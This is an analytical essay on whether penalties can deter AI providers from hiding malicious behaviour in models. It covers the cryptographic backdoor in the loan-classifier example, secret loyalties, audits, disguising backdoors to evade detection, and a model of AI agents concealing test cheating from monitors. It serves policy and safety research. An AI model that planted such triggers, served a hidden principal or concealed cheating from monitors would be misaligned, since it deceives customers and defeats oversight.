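# Can legal and reputational accountability deter AI model providers from hiding malicious behaviour?

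## What a model provider could hide, and why accountability might stop it

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than hand-written rules. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the program does well on example data. A model provider is a company, group or person that trains or adapts a model and supplies it to others, either as a file or as an online service. The customer is the person or organisation that obtains the model and relies on it. Customers usually know little about how the provider trained the model, so a dishonest provider could build in behaviour that benefits itself or somebody else and harms the customer. Accountability is one possible safeguard, because a sensible provider won't deceive customers if lawsuits, regulators and lost business would make the deception cost more than it earns.

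Organisations use models trained by others because most lack the computing power, data and expertise to train their own. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on the dangers of outsourced training, described businesses handing the job to cloud companies because few had the machines to do it themselves. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), only a few laboratories in the world now train foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that everyone else adapts.

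UK financial firms increasingly depend on outside suppliers for AI. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, outside suppliers accounted for 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the share was 53% among the systems firms rated as most material to their business. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had bought, compared with 77% for those they had built. For bought systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Vendors may also change a system after a firm has bought it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members discussed how little control firms may have over such changes, often made at short notice.

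### The bank and the loan classifier

The standard example of what a provider could do with this position comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A bank hires a fictional provider, Snoogle, to train a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories. This one approves or refuses loans based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested sum.

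The bank withholds some data from Snoogle, runs the finished classifier on it, and finds the accuracy that Snoogle promised. This check takes little effort and works as a measure of average performance on the kind of application the bank expects to receive, but it reveals almost nothing about inputs that hardly ever occur.

Snoogle can exploit that gap. During training, it builds a mechanism into the classifier and keeps a secret key to it. With the key, Snoogle can take any application and compute a nearly identical one that the classifier will approve. The change may affect only the last digits of the requested sum. For example, Snoogle might tell an applicant who would be rejected for a £20,000 loan to ask for £20,013. It can sell this advice as a "profile-cleaning" service long after it has delivered the classifier and collected its fee.

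Honest training would produce a classifier *h*, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). Snoogle's procedure instead produces another classifier, *g*, together with the key. A second procedure takes an application *x* and the key, and returns an application *x′* that is very close to *x* but gets the opposite answer, so *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*). Nobody without the key should be able to tell *g* from *h* by any feasible computation. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a provider can meet this requirement for some kinds of model.

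The bank, as the customer, loses money on the bad loans. Honest applicants are third parties, meaning that the model affects them even though they neither made nor bought it. They may pay more too if the bank raises its rates in response to its losses.

### Backdoors, secret loyalties and their look-alikes

Snoogle's mechanism is an example of hidden behaviour, which is behaviour that someone deliberately built into a model and concealed from the customer. It is also a backdoor, meaning that it appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Snoogle's trigger is a pattern in the digits, which Snoogle computes afresh for each application, but triggers can be much simpler. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper on tampering with AI systems, describes triggers as simple as a set phrase or a random string of letters. Its hypothetical examples include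 a coding assistant that slips subtle weaknesses into software when context suggests it is working for the US government, and a military drone that fails to engage any target bearing a certain visual mark. Both would otherwise behave as their buyers expect.

A model with a secret loyalty has a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, called its principal. Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, describes such a model as covertly pursuing goals for a specific actor while appearing to operate normally. For example, a purchasing assistant could slightly favour one vendor in every comparison, without a password or special phrase to trigger it.

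Backdoors and secret loyalties overlap. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties by how wide a range of circumstances activates them and how much freedom the model has in choosing how to act. A model that inserts one prepared flaw on seeing one password is at the narrow end of both scales, and is a backdoor that benefits somebody in particular. At the broad end, a model would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and use its own judgement about how to do so. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first experimental models with a narrow loyalty, in three sizes, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency for a broad loyalty, but thought models might acquire both in the near future.

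Secret loyalties make it harder to decide whom to hold accountable. Snoogle plants its backdoor and profits from it, but a secret loyalty may serve a government, or one executive acting without the firm's knowledge. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing commercial AI services, describes a malicious employee who adds poisoned examples to the training data and deletes them after training. The provider's management could then vouch in good faith for a poisoned model.

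The same paper describes another kind of cheating, by a provider that runs the model as an online service. The provider can answer queries with a cheaper model than the one the customer is paying for, or alter individual answers to steer the customer's decisions. The fraud is in the service around the model, and the model itself may be clean, so examining it could reveal nothing.

Hidden behaviour is both intentional and concealed. An ordinary bug is not intentional. If the loan classifier refuses everyone who leaves a field blank because a programmer mistakenly made it read blanks as zero income, the bank has a real problem, but nobody chose it and the provider has every reason to fix it. A disclosed policy is intentional but not concealed. A provider may instruct its model to favour certain views or its own products, but if it publishes those instructions, the customer can object or buy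 elsewhere.

Unintended faults produced by training are harder to distinguish from behaviour that a provider deliberately hides. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but said it was unintended and arose because the model could identify xAI as its maker. From the outside, this looked much like a secret loyalty, since the model deferred to one identifiable person and users had not been told. Distinguishing the two requires evidence of how the behaviour arose, which the behaviour alone does not provide.

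### The deterrence argument

A provider that contemplates hidden behaviour expects to gain something from it. The claim that accountability will hold it back rests on four premises.

1. Someone will find the behaviour and report it.
2. Investigators will trace it to the provider and prove that the provider, or someone on its staff, built it in deliberately.
3. A heavy penalty will follow, whether from a court, from a regulator or from customers who take their business away.
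4. The provider has something to lose, and weighs that loss before it acts.

If all four conditions hold and the penalty is large enough, given the chance of escaping it, the provider can expect to lose more than it gains by planting the behaviour.

Snoogle's scheme has an obvious weakness on the first premise, because a profile-cleaning service needs buyers and any buyer could inform on it. A spy agency that wanted the same backdoor for its own use would not have to tell anyone. Snoogle is better placed on the second premise, because it could blame a rogue engineer or say that its customers had found a common defect of the technology. Researchers have shown that small, well-chosen changes to an input can flip the answers of honestly trained classifiers too. The third premise depends on what the contract and the law provide and on how other banks react to the news. The fourth depends on what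 sort of firm Snoogle is, since an established company with many clients has much more to lose than one whose owners plan to close it next year.

All four premises concern what the provider believes. A firm that overrates the auditors may stay honest even if the audits are poor, and a firm that expects to outwit them may go ahead even if it would be caught. The person who decides may also have different things to gain or lose than the firm. Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider who is caught, and diplomatic damage and possible sanctions for a state. They worry particularly about senior executives, who can often override security controls and may influence the internal reviews that are supposed to catch them.

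Bogdanov and colleagues remark that malicious providers may face consequences if anyone can detect their tampering, and that an adversary would therefore want tampering that nobody can detect. A stiffer penalty gives a provider a reason not to tamper, but it also gives a provider that intends to tamper anyway a reason to work harder at hiding it. Which effect is stronger will depend on how hard it is to hide tampering well.

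Many customers already rely heavily on this argument, whether or not they would put it this way. The British firms that depend on vendor assurance and contracts are trusting promises, which are backed only by the vendor's honesty and the legal and reputational consequences it would face if found to have lied.

### Three positions

Some people who study secret loyalties argue that penalties can deter deliberate tampering, though they cannot prevent accidental misbehaviour. When a model acquires a bad goal by accident, the cause is a training process, which has nothing to lose and cannot reason about punishment. Someone who plants a loyalty on purpose could lose capital, a career, a reputation, personal freedom and access to the model. In their view, an attacker who expects to lose more than the loyalty is worth will not attempt it. Banerjee and Aarne are more cautious about employees who tamper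 with models. They say severe legal consequences provide "some deterrence", but employees' legitimate access and knowledge of the systems make an attack more likely to succeed if they are motivated to try.

Goldwasser and colleagues are far more pessimistic, describing their findings as "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability in the delegation of learning". By accountability they mean a customer's ability to check that a model it paid someone else to train is what the provider says it is, which is narrower than legal and reputational accountability. No feasible check reveals the backdoor in their setting, so they conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk that it contains one.

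They propose looking for methods that disable a backdoor without having to find it. The customer could demand a mathematical proof that the provider carried out the training correctly, train the delivered model a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor, or add random noise to every input to blur the trigger. They acknowledge that these methods have limits. Proofs of correct training suit a provider that only rents out computing power, but are much harder to arrange when the customer is also buying expertise. Some backdoors survive further training. Noise helps only if the customer knows roughly how large the provider's alterations are, and a provider that knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

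In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kwon and colleagues (2026) distinguish overt loyalties from secret ones. They write that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can "possibly" deal with overt loyalties, such as instructions in a company's published specification for its model. Secret loyalties, they argue, exist precisely to evade that kind of oversight and so "necessitate technical solutions". They do not think the technical task is hopeless, because a secret loyalty has to favour a specific principal, which gives defenders something definite to look for. They ask researchers, AI developers and governments to work on detecting such loyalties.

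## When a penalty outweighs the gain

The economic theory of deterrence compares what an offender expects to gain with what he expects to lose. Becker (1974) gave the theory its modern form in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker argued that a person chooses to commit an offence if he expects to benefit more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but not necessarily in their basic motives.

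### The basic condition

Let *G* be what a provider would gain from hidden behaviour and *S* the penalty, counting everything the provider would lose: fines, damages and business. Let *p* be the detection probability, and *q* the chance that, once someone has found the behaviour, investigators can prove that the provider planted it. The chance of punishment is then *p* × *q*. In Becker's framework the provider's expected satisfaction from going ahead is

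*pq* × *U*(*G* − *S*) + (1 − *pq*) × *U*(*G*),

where *U* measures how much the provider values a given sum. If it values money in simple proportion to the amount, this reduces to *G* − *pqS*. Staying honest brings it nothing extra, so the threat deters it when

*p* × *q* × *S* > *G*.

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. Because its terms multiply, halving the detection probability weakens deterrence as much as halving the fine, and if either chance is zero, no penalty is large enough to deter.

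Suppose Snoogle, the fictional firm that sold a bank a backdoored loan classifier, would gain $20m (*G*) from the profile-cleaning scheme and lose $400m (*S*) if punished. Suppose also that there is a one in five chance of anyone discovering the backdoor (*p* = 0.2), and that investigators could then prove the case half the time (*q* = 0.5). The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × $400m = $40m, twice the gain, so a calculating Snoogle stays honest. If the detection probability is only 0.05, the expected penalty drops to $10m and the scheme is profitable. The break-even point is *p* = *G* ÷ (*qS*) = 0.1.

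The simple condition assumes that Snoogle cares only about averages. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In his framework, this is true only of offenders who like risk. Those who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty than to a more certain one, and those indifferent to risk respond equally to both. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had the stronger effect. But those crimes included burglary and car theft, and are a poor guide to how an AI company's board thinks about risk.

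Other scholars doubt that offenders calculate in this way. Classical deterrence theory, as *Deterring corporate crime* (2022) describes it, assumes that people are narrowly self-interested. But *Battle for our Souls* (2023) draws on psychological evidence that people care about others, make most decisions intuitively, and respond to social condemnation as well as to sanctions. An engineer might therefore refuse to plant a profitable backdoor, or plant one without thinking about the odds. *Battle for our Souls* still applies a version of the basic condition to companies, arguing that corporate liability should eliminate their expected profit from misconduct.

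Deterrence depends on how likely the provider thinks punishment is. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, note that if people take a year to notice a change in enforcement, raising the chance of punishment from 10% to 15% may deter few of them in the meantime. By the same reasoning, a better method of finding backdoors deters providers only once they have heard of it and believe that customers will use it.

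### How large the fine should be

Snoogle's scheme is unprofitable only if the penalty exceeds *G* ÷ (*pq*), which is $200m with the original figures. But a court will seldom know what a provider stood to gain, and the usual benchmark is based on the harm instead. Polinsky and Shavell set the fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should be $4,000. Offenders then pay $1,000 on average, so they go ahead only if they gain more than the harm they do.

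Suppose Snoogle's bad loans cost the bank and other people $60m. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the benchmark fine is $600m. If a court ordered Snoogle only to pay for the damage, Snoogle's expected cost would be $6m, less than a third of what the scheme earns. Full compensation is therefore far too small a penalty when most cases never reach court.

By design, the benchmark permits offences whose gain exceeds their harm. That is reasonable for a factory deciding whether to pay for pollution, but much less so for fraud. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) acknowledge in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that the law should deter more offenders, possibly all of them, if their gains should not count as a benefit to society. A fine based on harm would still stop Snoogle, whose gain is smaller than the damage. It could fail against a purchasing assistant with a secret loyalty to one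 vendor, if the vendor gained a lot while each customer's measurable loss was small.

Very large fines appeal to a government that finds detection expensive. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, raising the fine from $4,000 to $10,000 and cutting the chance of punishment from 25% to 10% keeps the expected fine at $1,000 but lowers enforcement costs. This approach seems to suit hidden behaviour in AI models, because looking for it is hard, but the required penalties soon become enormous. Deterring Snoogle from a $20m scheme would take a penalty of more than $4bn if the chance of discovery were one in a hundred, and more than $40bn if it were one in a thousand.

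Huge fines for every offence would also remove what Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose a lesser offence over a worse one. If the fine for a slightly biased recommendation would already ruin a provider, a larger fine would not deter it from adding a backdoor that empties its customers' accounts.

### What the provider can actually lose

A provider cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and firms with too few assets to pay the penalty the law imposes. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything he has. In Shavell's model of accidents, where injurers are liable for whatever harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care. A provider's assets also limit what it can lose for hiding malicious behaviour, even though hiding it is deliberate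 rather than accidental.

If Snoogle is worth only $100m, a court order to pay $400m deters it no more than an order to pay $100m. The expected penalty at *p* = 0.2 falls from $40m to $10m. To deter this smaller Snoogle, the detection probability would have to exceed 0.4 instead of 0.1.

Delay also weakens the threat. Suppose that Snoogle collects its $20m at once but pays the $400m six years later, because detection and the lawsuit take time. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, the expected penalty of $40m is worth $40m ÷ 1.1⁶, or about $22.6m, on the day it decides, which is barely more than the gain. If the profits also arrived slowly, Snoogle would have to discount them as well, and the delay would matter less. The table combines these changes, with all figures invented.

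| Case | Detection probability | Most that Snoogle can lose | Expected penalty today | Detection probability needed to deter a $20m scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, prompt penalty | 0.2 | $400m | $40m | 0.10 |
| Large firm, weak detection | 0.05 | $400m | $10m | 0.10 |
| Large firm, six-year delay | 0.2 | $400m | $22.6m | 0.18 |
| Small firm, prompt penalty | 0.2 | $100m | $10m | 0.40 |
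| Small firm, six-year delay | 0.2 | $100m | $5.6m | 0.71 |

Out-of-court settlements can reduce the expected penalty further. Polinsky and Shavell observe that defendants settle because it lowers their expected loss, so settlements weaken deterrence unless the state raises penalties to compensate. Some settlements also let a defendant keep parts of its conduct secret. If a provider settled a backdoor case this way, its other customers might not learn that they should check their own models.

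Shavell considered several remedies for the judgment-proof problem, and some suit hidden behaviour better than others. One of the most familiar, compulsory liability insurance, makes a firm pay in advance, through its premium, for harm it could never pay for afterwards. But it improves the firm's conduct only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. When the insurer cannot, fully insured firms in Shavell's model take no care. An insurer that cannot tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one would charge both providers the same premium, so insurance might compensate the victims but would give Snoogle no incentive to avoid planting a backdoor.

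The law could also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets before entering the business. This would ensure that every provider had at least that much to lose, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that it may keep out parties with few assets who ought to be allowed in. His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage but would do about $100,000 on average. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who could easily pay for the average damage. In AI, such a rule would most burden small laboratories and volunteers who release models for free.

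The law can also hold the provider's parent company or shareholders liable. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that these parties have assets at stake and can control what the provider does. Prison is the remaining threat for people who have little money to lose. Polinsky and Shavell think it is especially useful against employees, because an employer can only cut their pay or dismiss them. Suppose a foreign government offers an engineer $2m to plant a backdoor, and the engineer owns a flat worth $300,000. No fine could outweigh the bribe, but several years in prison might.

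Punishing the dangerous act without waiting for harm also helps. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a firm that stores chemicals in a poor tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10m of damage. A penalty for ruptures would have to average $10m, but a penalty for using the tank need only average $1m, because it applies whether or not the tank ruptures. More firms can afford $1m. A backdoor may likewise lie unused for years, and a law against planting one could punish the provider before anyone triggered it.

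### Punishing the wrong provider

The basic condition assumes that an honest provider faces no penalty. But investigators can easily make mistakes about hidden behaviour. For example, a bank might find that tiny changes to an application flip the classifier's answer, and a court might conclude that the provider planted a backdoor, even though honestly trained classifiers can have the same weakness.

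Let *r* be the chance that an innocent provider suffers the penalty *S*. An honest provider now expects to lose *rS*. A dishonest one expects *G* − *pqS*. Honesty is the better choice when −*rS* is greater than *G* − *pqS*, which rearranges to

(*pq* − *r*) × *S* > *G*.

A penalty deters only to the extent that being guilty raises the penalty a person can expect. Polinsky and Shavell derive an equivalent formula for the deterrent, (1 − *ε*₁ − *ε*₂) × *p* × *f*. Here *f* is the fine, *ε*₁ is the chance that the authorities fail to hold a guilty suspect liable, and *ε*₂ is the chance that they wrongly hold an innocent suspect liable. The two formulas match if *q* = 1 − *ε*₁ and *r* = *p* × *ε*₂.

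With Snoogle's original figures, *pq* is 0.1. If innocent providers face a 2% chance of the same $400m penalty, the deterrent shrinks from $40m to $32m. At 5% it shrinks to $20m, which equals the gain, so honesty no longer has a financial advantage.

Lowering the standard of proof would make intent easier to establish, but it can weaken deterrence by exposing more honest providers to punishment. Suppose that under a strict standard *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.01, which gives a deterrent of (0.10 − 0.01) × $400m = $36m. A looser standard that raises *q* to 0.7 would convict more guilty providers, but if it also raises *r* to 0.06, the deterrent falls to (0.14 − 0.06) × $400m = $32m. With other numbers the change would help, so the case for a looser standard depends on how well investigators can tell a planted backdoor from an ordinary defect. Polinsky and Shavell add that wrongful punishment discourages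 people from taking up a useful activity. An honest firm facing a 6% chance of a $400m penalty might well decide not to sell loan classifiers.

### Cheats who fear discovery

Cryptographers have tried to guarantee in advance a minimum chance that cheating is discovered. They have mostly done this for secure multiparty computation, in which several parties who distrust one another compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Designers traditionally assumed either that a dishonest party would follow the rules while snooping on the messages it received, or that it would do anything to cheat. Guarding only against snooping takes little computation but gives weak protection, while guarding against every kind of cheating takes a lot of computation.

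Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed an intermediate kind of opponent, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but not if it is likely to be caught. They believed that this describes many business, financial, political and diplomatic settings, where institutions cannot risk the embarrassment and lost reputation that follow exposure. A covert adversary closely resembles the kind of provider assumed in the deterrence argument.

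The deterrence factor, *ε*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures protection. If a party attempts to cheat, the honest parties detect it with probability at least *ε*. A party that cheats in only 1% of runs can be caught in at most 1% of runs, so the definition ties the chance of detection to the chance of successful cheating. If a strategy cheats successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties detect the cheating with probability at least *ε* × *p*.

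An earlier version of the work, which Aumann and Lindell presented at a 2007 conference, shows how a designer can choose *ε*. One party prepares the joint computation in an encrypted form called a garbled circuit, and could cheat by preparing it wrongly. That party must send two copies. The other party opens one at random to check it and uses the remaining copy for the computation. A cheat who corrupts one copy has a one-in-two chance of being caught, so *ε* is 1/2. If there are ten copies and the checker opens nine, *ε* rises to 9/10. For the weakest version of their definition, the two-copy protocol takes just about twice the work of a standard protocol that protects only against snooping.

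If cheats are penalised whenever they are caught, deterrence requires *εS* > *G*. At *ε* = 1/2, a penalty of just over $40m would deter a $20m scheme, compared with $200m under Snoogle's original odds. The protocol also reports cheating only when it has occurred, so participants run little risk of accusing one another wrongly. Convincing an outside court requires evidence that outsiders can check, which other cryptographers have since worked on providing.

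In the strictest version of the definition, a party caught cheating learns nothing from the attempt. Aumann and Lindell compare letting the cheater keep what it learned to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. Snoogle would be in the robber's position, because it would have sold its advice to borrowers long before anyone discovered the backdoor. A court could confiscate the proceeds, but with a one-in-ten chance of punishment, this would add only $2m to the expected penalty.

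A deterrence factor is hard to derive from tests of AI models, because Aumann and Lindell's definition requires the guarantee to hold for every feasible way of cheating. An audit that finds 90% of the backdoors in a test collection does not have an *ε* of 0.9, because a provider can choose the kind of backdoor that the audit misses. Any feasible inspection of the finished model has an *ε* close to zero against the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed.

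### Penalties that encourage concealment

The analysis so far assumes a fixed probability of detection, but providers can change it. A provider can choose whether to keep detailed records of who altered its training data and whether to investigate strange results. A heavy penalty may push it towards the choices that make discovery less likely.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified this problem in American law. Under the traditional rule, a company is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it tried to prevent them and reported them afterwards. A company that looks for such crimes therefore increases its chance of punishment.

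Suppose, again with invented figures, that Snoogle's managers are honest but there is a 4% chance that an employee will plant a backdoor. Without proper records, Snoogle has a 5% chance of being punished for a planted backdoor, so its expected penalty is 0.04 × 0.05 × $400m = $0.8m. Keeping full records of every training run would deter half of the would-be culprits, reducing the 4% to 2%. But the records would also raise the chance of punishment for a planted backdoor to 40%. Snoogle's expected penalty would then quadruple to 0.02 × 0.4 × $400m = $3.2m, even though the risk to its customers had halved.

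The problem affects only some safeguards. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguish preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder, from policing measures, which make punishment more likely. Limiting the number of employees who can access the training data is preventive, and a company facing strict liability has good reason to do it. Keeping logs, investigating suspicions and reporting the findings are policing measures, and the company needs some reward for taking them.

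Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend high penalties, with a reduction for companies that police themselves and report what they find. In the example, ignoring the cost of the records, Snoogle would be better off keeping them if the penalty for companies that did so were below $100m. Arlen and Kraakman don't recommend letting such companies off completely, because a company that escapes all liability by behaving reasonably ignores the harm its business still does and expands too far. They would set the reduced penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection.

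Leniency can work even for deliberate offenders, but it still depends on their fear of detection. Polinsky and Shavell consider a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection, so the expected fine is $100. If offenders who confess pay $95, they will confess, and the law deters almost as well as before. The authorities also save the cost of identifying them, which would be considerable for hidden behaviour. With Snoogle's original figures, the expected penalty is $40m. A reduced penalty of $39m would induce a guilty Snoogle to confess and would still far exceed its $20m gain. At a detection probability of 0.05, though, Snoogle would confess only if it paid less than $10m, so it could plant the backdoor, confess and keep more than half of its gain.

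Getting the discount right has proved difficult. The US Sentencing Guidelines for organisations, introduced in 1991, reduce fines for companies that have compliance programmes, report crimes or cooperate. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argued that the reductions were too small to outweigh the added risk of punishment, particularly for large companies whose managers took part in the crime. Crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before, which fits her argument but does not prove it. From 1999, federal prosecutors went further and increasingly declined to prosecute companies that cooperated.

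Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, thinks the resulting system is now "more carrots than sticks". He objects to generous credit for compliance programmes that have failed, and says that even record fines seldom move a company's share price. Arlen's argument and Coffee's can be reconciled, because a company responds to the gap between the penalty for silence and the penalty for confession, and a government can widen that gap by raising the first as well as by lowering the second. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* suggests that the probability of crime first falls and then rises as punishment for self-reporting companies becomes milder, which favours moderate leniency.

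These arguments mainly concern companies that ignore malicious behaviour. A provider that plants a backdoor on purpose can also spend money on hiding it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models a similar choice mathematically, but for AI agents in training, so it applies to providers only by analogy. Its agents can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly, or report that a task is impossible. A monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*₀ and concealed cheating with a lower probability *d*ₖ. The penalty for being caught is losing the reward, which is worth 1. If concealment reduces an agent's payoff by *c*, concealed cheating has a higher expected payoff than open cheating whenever *d*₀ − *d*ₖ > *c*.

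On tasks the agent knows it cannot solve, the penalty eliminates cheating only if *d*ₖ > 1 − *c* − *k*, where *k* is the cost of cheating itself. When both costs are small, the monitor has to catch nearly all concealed cheating. Adding a fine on top of the lost reward makes concealment even more attractive relative to open cheating. But a large enough fine can stop both, as long as the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. In Hochberg's illustrative example, the fine has to be more than 8.7 times the reward.

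Hochberg says nobody has yet tested whether these conditions apply to training large language models. His reanalysis of 266 published training runs doesn't show that penalties increased concealment. Some of the trained models passed a visible test of their code much more often than the full set of tests, which may be a sign of cheating. This gap exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 at the highest penalty.

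The analogy still helps show how a higher penalty affects a company that can hide its tampering. Suppose Snoogle can spend $5m to disguise its backdoor, which cuts the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.05. A crude backdoor would lose $20m on average, because the expected penalty is $40m and the gain is only $20m. A disguised one would earn $20m − $10m − $5m = $5m, so the $400m penalty leads Snoogle to hide its backdoor better rather than stop tampering. Doubling the penalty to $800m increases the advantage of disguise over crude tampering, but the disguised backdoor now loses $5m on average, so Snoogle gives it up. If the disguise cut the detection probability to 0.005, however, the penalty would have to exceed $6bn to deter Snoogle.

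Hochberg finds two responses that do not always favour concealment: paying agents for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, and removing the reward for cheating. A customer can sometimes do the equivalent of the second by making the hidden behaviour worthless. Snoogle's trigger was in the last digits of the requested sum. If the bank rounded every request to the nearest thousand pounds before passing it to the classifier, and Snoogle had not expected this, an applicant who asked for £20,013 would get the same answer as one who asked for £20,000, and Snoogle would have no working trigger to sell.

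## How likely hidden behaviour is to be found

Nobody knows how likely real AI providers' hidden behaviour is to be found, because an estimate would have to count the behaviour that no one has found. The available evidence is indirect. Cryptographers have proved limits on what any inspection of a model can reveal, researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models and then looked for it, and economists have studied how other kinds of corporate fraud were discovered.

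### What inspection cannot reveal

A black-box audit can only send inputs to a model and look at its answers. A white-box audit can also read the model's weights and code. Goldwasser and colleagues defined undetectability for both. Suppose a test *T* examines a model and outputs 1 if it classes the model as backdoored. As before, *h* is an honestly trained model and *g* a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time, the difference

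Pr[*T*(*g*) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1]

is too small to matter in practice. A test that wrongly flags 3% of honest models will then flag about 3% of backdoored ones too.

A test like that adds nothing to deterrence, because it exposes honest and dishonest providers to punishment equally.

The black-box result needs only a mild assumption, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, a dishonest provider can backdoor any model so that nobody without the key can find even one input on which its answer differs from the original model's. Reading the code does not help anyone find such an input, but it may show an auditor that the model contains something extra, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to conceal in this version.

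The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Even an auditor who receives the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training cannot tell the two models apart. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of neural network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of computation between input and output. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are infeasible to solve. The other assumes this of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. A loan classifier could be this simple, but a large language model has many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of its weights, so the result does not extend to it.

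If one of Snoogle's buyers informed on it, the bank could also learn more about the white-box version than the black-box one. With the white-box version, anyone who has seen one altered application can alter others in the same way, so a single borrower could give the bank a working key. The black-box version is non-replicable, meaning that seeing altered applications does not help anyone produce new ones. The informer could then give the bank only examples, though a few might be enough to start an investigation.

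### Later proofs and the state of the assumptions

Researchers have since extended the white-box result to more kinds of model, usually under stricter conditions. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended it to neural networks in general and to language models. Their proof applies only if honest providers also obfuscate their models, scrambling the code so that a reader learns almost nothing about how it works. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, say the necessary kind of obfuscation is still impractical. They proved their own result for trained image classifiers. Cautious customers could also refuse to buy obfuscated models.

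Bogdanov and colleagues proved that hidden behaviour can be undetectable in a class of deep networks, even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. The proof applies only if the first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses the input, and the later layers don't distort distances too much. If the first layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, no test can beat guessing by more than roughly √(*m*/*n*), so the guarantee is strong only when *m* is much smaller than *n*. In their demonstration on small pictures of clothing, *n* was 784 and *m* was 256, which gives a bound of about 0.57 and so guarantees very little. They left an exact figure for future work.

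This backdoor also differs from Snoogle's in that it lets its owner make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 is weaker than it looked, because people without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the key does. This weakness doesn't make the backdoor easier to detect and, if anything, would help a provider pass it off as an ordinary flaw.

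In November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results on lattice problems, which raised the question of whether the lattice assumption still holds. The most prominent was a faster quantum algorithm for attacking certain lattices with a special algebraic structure. A panel of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. The panel thought some of the other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concluded that lattice-based cryptography remains unbroken. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on the difficulty of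 arbitrary lattices, so it still appears to hold.

The planted clique assumption was also unbroken in September 2026. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that decades of effort have produced no efficient algorithm for finding hidden groups much smaller than the square root of the network's size.

Either assumption could still fail, and customers may keep copies of a model for years. A provider that relies on one of these backdoors therefore risks someone finding a much faster algorithm while the provider can still be punished. The version by Bogdanov and colleagues avoids this risk because its concealment does not depend on limits to anyone's computing power.

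### What audits and scanners have found

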